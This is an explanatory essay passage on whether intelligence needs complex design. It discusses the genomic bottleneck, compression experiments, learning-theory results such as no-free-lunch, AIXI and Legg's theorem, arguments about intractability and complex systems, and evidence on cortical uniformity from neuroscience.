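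### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador counts only the bits needed to list which neurons connect to which. Choosing one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Listing 100 trillion connections would therefore take 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. With the more recent count of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone, the list would take about a million times the genome's capacity.

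| What the bits describe | Approximate number of bits |
|---|---|
| Brain's share of the human–chimpanzee difference, according to Nielsen | 125 million |
| The same share with complete ape genomes | 390 million to 1 billion |
| Brain's share of the compressed genome, according to Kurzweil | 200 million |
| The whole human genome, uncompressed | 6 billion |
| A list of the brain's connections, according to Zador | 3.7 quadrillion |
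| A list with ten numbers per connection, according to Nielsen | 70 quadrillion |

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Any innate structure that evolves has to be compressed into the genome as rules for wiring up a brain. The bottleneck arises in large brains. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and so about 91,000 possible connections. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, which is ample room to list every connection, and the wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

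A rule can be much shorter than a description of the wiring it produces. Zador gives the example "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", which is enough to wire a grid of any size, though he admits that such a nervous system wouldn't be very interesting. His other example is an instruction to search for the network that plays Go best, starting with only the rules of the game. This instruction is almost as short, but following it takes an enormous amount of trial and error, so most of the finished network's complexity comes from the search.

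At most about one part in 600,000 of the information in the brain's wiring can be inherited, so the rest must come from experience and chance. This counts against the premise that the brain's complexity has to come from design. However, no one knows how much of the rest matters for intelligence, and a defender of the complexity argument can reply that only the inherited part is important.

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. Rules that must be short must also be general, so they may work in situations that an animal's ancestors never encountered. He notes that one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so humans could have evolved a larger one. This is weak evidence, because a very large genome may consist mostly of repeated sequences and contain no more design than a small one.

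### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador and three colleagues later built an artificial version of the bottleneck, described in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A small network, which represents the genome, generates the weights of a much larger one. Each unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing neurons recognise each other. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for each pair produces all the large network's weights.

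The researchers found suitable small networks by repeating three steps:

1. They trained the large network on its task for a short time.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a new set of weights, from which the large network started its next round.

The small network can't store every weight, so it can only keep patterns that it can express compactly. Over many rounds, the process produces large networks that are good at the task and easy to compress. All of the training used gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from real evolution, in which what an animal learns during its life doesn't rewrite its genes.

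Their first task was recognising handwritten digits. The large network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, which makes 636,010 adjustable numbers. After ordinary training from random weights, it was right about 98% of the time. The table shows its accuracy before any training, on images the researchers had kept out of the whole process.

| Where the starting weights came from | Adjustable numbers in the small network | Compression | Accuracy before training |
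|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | none | 10% |
| A small network | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% |
| A smaller network | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell back to 10%. The small network had therefore encoded which connections should be strong, not just a good overall mix of strengths.

Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether the compressed rules helped with related tasks, with mixed results. Weights generated for recognising digits gave no advantage in recognising clothing, and the network learned slightly more slowly than it did from random weights. A larger network for colour photographs of cats, aeroplanes and other things did better. With 92-fold compression, it got 76% right before training, compared with 89% when fully trained. Starting from those weights, it learned to read house numbers in street photographs in about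 one pass through the training data instead of 20. That was as fast as when the researchers transferred all the original weights uncompressed. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to general features of images. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower.

One experiment supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck can be useful. In a simulation where a cheetah-like figure has to run forwards, uncompressed networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, while networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, because tricks like sliding didn't carry over. However, the networks were compressed less than fivefold, and a real genome has to achieve far more compression than that.

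*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) describes a model closer to biology. A unit's position determines how active each of a few imaginary genes is, and a table of interactions between the genes determines the connections. A recipe of roughly 150 numbers generated a network of more than 600,000 weights, a compression of about 4,000-fold, and the network recognised digits with over 80% accuracy. But a non-biological method that builds the weights from random patterns did about as well with the same number of adjustable values, so the compression was possible largely because recognising digits is easy. Neither set of experiments shows that a comparably short recipe exists for harder abilities, such as understanding a conversation.

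### What the inherited bits might encode

We can't tell from the genome's capacity how evolution has used it. The same number of bits could describe a learning algorithm, innate behaviour, or a mixture of the two.

A learning algorithm could fit into a very small part of the genome. At Kurzweil's conversion rate of 25 bytes per line of code, a 5,000-line algorithm would take a million bits, less than 1% of Nielsen's 125 million. The rest could describe architecture, emotions and reflexes. But 125 million bits could equally describe a thousand specialised modules of more than 600 lines each. The many evolved programs that evolutionary psychologists propose would therefore also fit, as long as each is a compact rule rather than a wiring diagram.

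Zador thinks that much of the genome's capacity encodes innate structure, since many animals can walk or hunt very soon after birth. He sees this structure as complementing learning. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore an open space, which suggests that the ability to make maps is innate, but each map's contents depend on where the rat has been. Some of the inherited information may therefore make particular things easy to learn, which researchers call an inductive bias.

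The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues don't help decide between a learning algorithm and innate behaviour. Their small networks encoded only a large network's starting weights, and the researchers supplied gradient descent separately. In the tests with colour photographs, compression made the large network perform better at the start of training but didn't make it learn any faster. The researchers suggest that later versions could develop the learning rules and the wiring together.

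### The short time since humans and chimpanzees split

Yoo and colleagues date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, this is about 220,000 to 250,000 generations. Vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years, so the differences between human and chimpanzee thought evolved in roughly the last 1% of that time.

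Complicated organs evolve step by step, so a few million years leave little time for many new mental organs to evolve. Evolution seems more likely to have enlarged and adjusted what was already there. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Zador sees no evidence that it uses any fundamental neurobiological principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Yoo and colleagues identified human-specific genes associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, but these are modified copies of older genes.

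If this is right, language and abstract reasoning didn't need much new design, which counts against the idea that each distinctively human ability has its own elaborate evolved module. What humans and chimpanzees have in common could still be complex. Yudkowsky's argument was about the machinery that separates a human from an amoeba, and most of that is far older than the split between humans and chimpanzees. The timing is also consistent with a few genetic changes having had large effects, or with part of the difference not being genetic, because language let people build up knowledge over generations.

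In 2019, Zador concluded from the timing that once AI matched a mouse, which it was still far from doing, the step to human intelligence might be small. Language models now write essays and solve difficult mathematical problems, while robots still struggle with movements that small animals manage easily. Reasoning evolved late but wasn't the hardest ability for engineers to reproduce, which fits Zador's view that it is relatively easy to achieve. However, they didn't need to build an artificial mouse first.

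### Finding a short recipe

Even if a short recipe for intelligence exists, it may be extremely hard to find. There are 2^125,000,000 possible strings of 125 million bits, a number with more than 37 million digits. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible recipes of 1,000 bits, which is five lines of code at Kurzweil's rate, and that is still too many for anyone to find the right one by trying them at random.

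Evolution builds on whatever works, but it still needed hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, countless quadrillions of individuals to produce the brain's design. Engineers can borrow ideas from the brain and use gradient descent, but finding a short recipe can still take a lot of work. In their digit experiments, Shuvaev and colleagues needed 500 rounds of training, with 10,000 images in each, to arrive at a recipe of 613 numbers for a task that AI researchers consider easy.

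For the same reason, the size of the genome is no basis for predicting when scientists will understand the brain. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn, and so had no grounds for expecting them to understand its principles within two decades. A compressed genome of 50 million bytes isn't such a measure. The genome's limited capacity is a good reason to doubt that intelligence needs trillions of lines of hand-written code, but it doesn't show how close researchers are to knowing how to produce intelligence.

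## Mathematical results on what simple learners can do

The size of the genome doesn't settle whether a short recipe for intelligence exists. Mathematicians and computer scientists have also studied the question by trying to prove what any learner can or can't do. Some of their results seem to rule out a simple general learner, but each depends on assumptions about the problems the learner faces, and those assumptions determine how far the result applies to intelligence.

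### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem, under which, averaged over every possible problem, all learners do equally well on cases outside their training data.

Suppose that each day is either dry (D) or wet (W), and that a learner sees two days of weather and predicts the third. One learner, Repeat, predicts that the third day will be like the second. Another, Switch, predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences:

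| Weather on the three days | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | right | wrong |
| DDW | wrong | right |
| DWD | wrong | right |
| DWW | right | wrong |
| WDD | right | wrong |
| WDW | wrong | right |
| WWD | wrong | right |
| WWW | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No other learner can do better, because every possible pair of days is followed by a dry day in one case and a wet day in the other.

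In symbols, let E(A, f) be learner A's error rate on unseen cases when the true pattern is f. Then for any two learners A and B:

Σ_f E(A, f) = Σ_f E(B, f)

The sum gives every pattern equal weight, so weather that changes daily counts as much as weather that stays the same. If the weather never changed more than once in three days, DWD and WDW would be impossible. Repeat would then be right in four of the six remaining patterns and Switch in two.

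Most of the patterns in the sum have no regularities to learn. Fewer than one in a thousand of the ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to a million inputs can be described in a form at least eleven bits shorter than the full list. If the world were a random draw from these patterns, no brain or machine could learn anything from experience. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that whether learning from experience works at all is a contingent fact about the universe. The theorem also fails in some settings. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists it alongside "free lunch" results for continuous spaces and for coevolution.

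The theorem implies that any successful learner, simple or complicated, needs an inductive bias that suits its world. It doesn't imply that the bias has to be complicated, and Repeat's bias, for example, can be described in one sentence.

### AIXI

A preference for short explanations might be a bias that works for many problems. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to define a general agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its actions like this:

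1. Consider every program that could be generating the observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that conflict with what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that later actions will also be the best available.

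The whole definition fits on one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a_k is the action at step k, e_k is the observation and reward that follow, r_k is the reward alone, and m is the last step. The programs q run on a universal computer U, and ℓ(q) is the length of q.

No computer can run AIXI, because the second step requires knowing what every program will do. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter also defined a computable version that only considers programs up to a certain length and running time. The number of steps it needs for each action doubles with each bit added to the length limit, and exceeds 10³⁰⁰ when the limit is 1,000 bits.

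The one-line definition also leaves out the choice of U, which determines which programs are short. Even AIXI needs a suitable inductive bias, which depends on this choice. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice can make AIXI stick to an almost arbitrary course of action forever, because it expects that any departure would probably lead to disaster.

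AIXI is good evidence that a general problem-solver can have a short definition. It doesn't show that simple learning algorithms can produce intelligence, because nobody can run AIXI.

### Legg's theorem

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by length. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, then Hutter's student, proved that no predictor a computer can run is both as simple and as general.

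Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is its description length. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg's theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the complexity of the predictor and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. To be sure of learning every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor must itself contain roughly a million bits.

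The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so the predictor is always wrong. For example, if Repeat first predicts 0 and then always predicts the previous digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, ... A program for such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its output, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it fails on must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about n.

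Of these results, Legg's gives the complexity argument the most support, but it is about learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that fails on one simple sequence may still learn others that are far more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random bits, even though what it learns takes a billion bits to write down.

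Sequences that require a complex predictor are also very unusual. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits seen so far. If a sequence defeats this predictor, its first n digits must take at least 2ⁿ steps to compute for infinitely many n. For 300 digits, that is already about 10⁹⁰ steps, so Legg describes such sequences as practically impossible to compute.

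This short predictor is useless in practice, since a single prediction after 100 digits could take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Faster predictors face a version of the original problem, because if a predictor is fast, a sequence in which each digit differs from its prediction is also fast to compute. Legg notes that his theorem still holds when the measure of complexity includes computing time, so no predictor that is both simple and fast can learn every sequence that is simple and fast to compute.

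But intelligence doesn't require this either. A person who saw the digits of pi from the millionth onwards would think they were random, even though a short program can print them. Events also aren't usually set up to contradict a particular learner's predictions.

Legg also proved that, in any given system of axioms, nobody can prove that a predictor is general beyond a certain level, even when it is. That level is probably around n = 1,000. He concluded that developing very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental.

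Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that an agent exploring an unfamiliar world without a teacher can learn efficiently only if it starts with the right building blocks for its environment, and that it needs more of them to pursue a wider range of goals. In his account, any missing blocks can come only from evolution or blind search. He offers these principles as hypotheses and doesn't prove them.

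Raj also estimates how long evolution would take to produce an agent that learns as well as a human. He assumes the agent needs 400 million bits and that evolution finds 30 of them per generation, so the process takes about 13 million generations. Testing a finished agent takes 25 years and testing a rudimentary one takes much less, so he uses an average of 12.5 years per generation. The total is about 170 million years.

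The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Raj bases the 400 million bits on estimates of the useful information in the human genome, and he acknowledges that the smallest equally capable learner might be a very different size. Engineers can also test a candidate in much less than 12.5 years, and gradient descent isn't a blind search. Even if Raj is right that a learner must start with a substantial amount of information, 400 million bits is tiny compared with the information needed to describe the wiring of an adult brain.

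### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that machine learning can't produce human-like intelligence in practice. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but argue that finding it is intractable, meaning the time required grows explosively with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, 100³ steps is a million, which a computer can do easily, while 2¹⁰⁰ steps is a 31-digit number.

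They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has this form:

- **Given:** a limit K on the size of the program, and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
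- **Find:** a program A of at most K bits such that Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that are human-like in situation s. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, a random choice is right 1% of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as the length n of the situations increases. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirements this weak so that the real task would be harder than the one in their proof.

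The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of digits and y is a single digit, and promises that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. A rule can be short and still be very hard to discover from its output, as with a good secret code.

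The argument then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose there were a fast learning method, M, that solved AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its samples to M, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
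5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if Hirahara's problem has no fast solution. So M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing them as such. They also reject learning one ability at a time, because if engineers could learn the parts and join them quickly, they would have a fast way of producing the whole, which they argue is impossible.

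### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy says the mistake is in the second step. M is supposed to learn from samples of human behaviour, but the proof allows samples from any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on secret codes. The proof therefore shows at most that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns are unlearnable.

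He adds that the same proof would rule out learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because replacing human behaviour with photo labels leaves the mathematics unchanged. But a neural network learned to classify ImageNet pictures in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

The underlying mistake is to confuse the worst case with the actual case. Guerzhoy compares learning human behaviour to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy if each condition involves only two of these values. Proving that a particular list is hard requires looking at that list, and proving that human behaviour is hard to learn likewise requires facts about human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot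 of structure. For instance, someone's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to allow for inductive biases, since a learner whose biases suit human behaviour might succeed where a blind search fails. Another approach would be to look for some part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. One candidate is people's ability to follow algorithms, since some algorithms produce output that is extremely hard to predict. But people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and the written steps would make the learning problem easier. People may also follow only well-known algorithms, whose code could be in the training data.

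Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some reason nobody has identified. Van Rooij has continued to rely on the theorem, for example in an article warning psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems. The main text of that article contains no answer to Guerzhoy's objection.

Even without that objection, the theorem would be an odd basis for the complexity argument, because it covers every learning method and would rule out complicated ones along with simple ones. Children also learn to behave like the people around them in under twenty years. They have innate biases and can interact with people instead of only studying samples, but the theorem does not rule out giving an artificial learner helpful biases too.

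### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI software company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title as the book, calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI. Landgrebe and Smith keep the same core argument in the second edition, which came out after language models had become widely used.

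In outline, they reason like this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) use "complex" in a technical sense, which Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, breaks into seven features. A complex system changes its own composition over time. It has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways and can change their functions. Several physical forces act in it at once. Averages over its possible states don't predict its path. A supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Finally, it is chaotic, so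 a tiny initial difference can become large later.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is about the world rather than the brain. Intelligent creatures have to deal with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and they claim that software can't do this because it can't model those systems well enough. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, but that this doesn't mean it can discover the rules of activities in an open environment. The article also reports their view that engineers can't even build a machine to rival a crow.

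Simon answers the second argument with a dilemma. If rough models are good enough for dealing with the world, software can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't deal with the world either. People don't predict hurricanes or market crashes at all precisely, and computer models, though flawed, are arguably their best tools for dealing with hurricanes.

He also doubts that accurate enough models will always be out of reach, citing NASA's recent success in steering spacecraft to asteroids. That example is weak, because the motion of a spacecraft is far more orderly than the weather. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects more generally that Landgrebe and Smith argue only that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To prove impossibility, they would need to show that no other type could exist, and they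 don't. Rapaport also points out that the complex-systems specialists they cite describe such systems as algorithmic and deny that the systems are incomprehensible.

### Whether producing intelligence requires modelling a brain

The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that engineers have to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. He thinks most AI researchers want a machine that does what intelligent people do, by whatever means. There is also no generic human brain to copy. Human abilities vary, so a machine would only need to fall within the human range.

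The machine also doesn't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are far less reliable than that, and that a reasonable standard is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents overall.

Even copying the brain's complexity wouldn't require predicting what a particular brain will do. In Simon's analogy, meteorologists can build models that behave like hurricanes in general, even if nobody can build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Building an intelligent machine requires at most a model that behaves like brains in general, though uploading a person's mind might require one that predicts what that person's brain will do.

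A one-line formula shows the difference. A computer starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). For almost any starting number, the results vary chaotically. If a second computer starts with a value that differs by 0.0001, the gap between their results roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 14 steps one computer's results no longer help predict the other's. Neither computer has to predict the other to run the same kind of chaotic system.

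Natural selection and parents both produce brains without having a mathematical model of one. Engineers similarly specify a neural network's architecture and learning algorithm without knowing in advance what its weights will be. Landgrebe and Smith also raise an objection specific to learning, that no distribution exists from which engineers could sample adequate training data for language, because its use depends so much on changing contexts and intentions. Van Rooij and colleagues, by contrast, assume for the sake of argument that Dr. Ingenia has perfect samples. Language models now hold long conversations after training on very imperfect data, so such data are adequate for that much, though Landgrebe and Smith could deny that this amounts to mastering language.

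They could also drop the claim about emulation and argue that nothing can be intelligent unless it has the seven features of a complex system. This would bring them very close to the complexity argument. Simon doesn't find it obvious that intelligence needs these features, and he sees no clear reason why software can't have them. One of his examples is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that move, collide and build other patterns, and some arrangements can carry out any computation.

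Simon thinks that neural networks have several of the features too, especially during training. Their weights keep changing, gradient descent can get stuck in one region of possible weights, and a small change in the starting point can lead to a different final network. If intelligence does require complexity of this kind, a simple learning algorithm may be able to generate it, although these resemblances alone don't make a network intelligent.

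## Comparing cell types, brain regions and species

Mathematics doesn't show how varied the brain's learning mechanisms are. If each human ability relied on a separate mechanism, that would be some reason to think intelligence needs many of them, but if most abilities relied on the same one, a single mechanism could evidently do a great deal. Most of the debate is about the neocortex, because people depend on it for language, planning and much of perception.

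### Mountcastle's case for cortical uniformity

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex processes signals in basically the same way. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part also runs roughly the same learning algorithm. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain theorist, popularized the idea in his book *On Intelligence* (2004).

One of Mountcastle's reasons was that the neocortex looks similar almost everywhere under a microscope, with six layers and the same main kinds of neuron. When he lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats in the 1950s, he also found that neurons directly above and below one another responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns, and he thought evolution had enlarged it mainly by adding more columns. The human cortex has roughly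 a thousand times the area of a mouse's but is only two or three times as thick.

On this view, an area's function depends on its connections. The visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and the same tissue could have learned to handle sound if it had received signals from the ears. Evolution would then have had to produce only one good circuit and copy it, and the instructions for that would fit easily into a small genome.

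### Marcus, Marblestone and Dean's ten computations

In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean objected that after nearly forty years neuroscientists still didn't agree on whether a standard cortical circuit exists. They also saw little evidence that such a circuit could explain language and abstract thought. They noted that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language, which was true in 2014 but isn't now.

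The accompanying document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, suggests that the cortex has a varied set of building blocks, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Its table lists ten computations that different circuits might perform. Some are fairly simple, such as gain control, which keeps a neuron's response within a useful range when its input gets stronger. The hardest to explain is variable binding, which temporarily attaches an item to a general role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of chased, and be able to swap the two animals' roles.

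Neuroscientists have proposed several ways the brain might do this. One proposal is that a pattern of activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works like an address that directs signals to another part. Another is that the brain represents "subject" and "dog" as long lists of numbers and combines them by a kind of multiplication, so that the same wiring could also combine "subject" with "cat". Marcus and colleagues say that researchers still need experiments to tell such proposals apart.

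They also give anatomical evidence that cortical areas differ:

- The motor cortex largely lacks the fourth layer, which receives much of the input in sensory areas.
- Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times more spines (the tiny bumps on which they receive signals) than those in the primary visual cortex.
- One type of inhibitory neuron makes up about 75% of the inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex, while a different type is the most common in the prefrontal cortex, at about 45%.
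- When a neuron fires repeatedly, most excitatory synapses in the cortex get weaker for a short time, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger. This may help to keep information in mind.

They suggest that the cortex could look more uniform than it is, because two neurons of the same shape in the same layer might carry different molecular tags that lead them to form different connections. They also doubt that experiments on ferrets with rewired brains show that cortical areas are interchangeable.

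This evidence makes it hard to believe that all cortical areas are identical, but few supporters of uniformity believe that. The table is weaker evidence. Marcus and colleagues call it a preliminary "guess" based on a survey of other researchers' proposals, and they assign two of its ten computations, gain control and information routing, to many cortical areas. More importantly, ten computations don't require ten learning algorithms. Their document mentions the Neural Turing Machine, an artificial network with a separate memory. It learned by gradient descent and seemed to acquire procedures that need variable binding.

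### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, tried to explain all ten computations in the table with a single algorithm. In his sketch, the cortex builds many small models, each of which predicts sensory input or which other models will be active. Compatible models can combine, so a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" together make a model of a purple jar. The cortex keeps searching for the combination that best fits its input and the person's goals. His answers for five of the ten show how this is supposed to work.

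| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid recognition | Visual system | Fast pathways activate the likeliest models, and slower ones check them |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | A model fades gradually after use instead of switching off |
| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia (clusters of neurons deep in the brain) | The basal ganglia learn which patterns lead to reward and strengthen them |
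| Sequencing | Language and motor areas, prefrontal cortex | Models in every area can include the order of events |
| Variable binding | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and other higher areas | A model of a sentence combines smaller models, such as "noun followed by verb" |

Byrnes argued that even vision requires learning sequences, since people learn what a splash looks like as easily as what a still object looks like.

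The reply shows at most that one algorithm could conceivably cover the whole table. Byrnes didn't build or test such an algorithm, and he admitted he had hardly looked into several entries. He later added a warning that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience, that it contains mistakes and confusions, and that he keeps it online only for historical interest. The post is therefore a poor basis for claiming that anyone has answered Marcus, Marblestone and Dean.

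Byrnes still accepted cortical uniformity, though. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series he first published in 2022 and has since revised, he writes that anyone who thoroughly understood one cortical area would be well on the way to understanding all the others. He compares the differences between areas to the choices an engineer makes when using the same learning algorithm for different tasks, such as the number of units in a network and the error it is trained to reduce. He also points out that the six-layered cortex changes gradually into older parts with only three layers. Two unrelated algorithms, such as one that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles, don't have a series of useful intermediate forms.

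The gradual transitions are suggestive, but anatomists observe them in the tissue, and the computation might change more abruptly. Researchers can also interpret the same kind of evidence in opposite ways. *Cross-Regional Gradient of Dendritic Morphology in Isochronically-Sourced Mouse Supragranular Pyramidal Neurons* reports that the branching of pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the mouse cortex varies along a gradient from region to region. It concludes that the mouse cortex has no uniform excitatory circuit. Byrnes could call the same gradient a change of settings. The disagreement is partly about how different two circuits must be to count as running different algorithms, and there is no agreed standard for that.

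A uniform cortex can still be complicated. A standard cortical circuit has several kinds of neuron. Pyramidal cells send signals to other areas. Some inhibitory neurons act on the bodies of pyramidal cells and control when they fire, others act on the branches where input arrives, and a third kind mostly inhibits other inhibitory neurons, which reduces the inhibition of pyramidal cells. If each kind contributes differently to learning, the shared algorithm could be complicated, but a single description would still cover every copy in the brain.

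### What the cell atlases found

Until recently, many neuroscientists expected the cortex to have the brain's greatest variety of cells, because it does so much sophisticated work. In 2004, one estimate was that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. Researchers can now identify cell types throughout the brain by measuring which genes are active in individual cells.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, collected about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted the nuclei into groups and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the results. This produced 4,998 groups, 97% of them types of neuron. They then matched the groups to positions in thin slices of a mouse brain and counted how many types it took to account for 95% of the mapped points in each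 region. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The hypothalamus is a small region that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and much else, and the other three make up the brainstem.

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023), Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues analysed about 4 million cells by somewhat different methods and found 5,322 types. Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the human brain in the same year and also found especially high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. The pattern is therefore probably not specific to mice or to one laboratory.

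The exact numbers are less meaningful. Yao and colleagues arrange their 5,322 types into 1,201 larger groups, then 338, then 34, and any of these could count as the number of cell types. They also found that the upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, has fewer types that differ greatly from one another, while the lower part has many more types that are more closely related. Some of the lower part's extra diversity may therefore consist of variations among similar types.

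### The learning and steering subsystems

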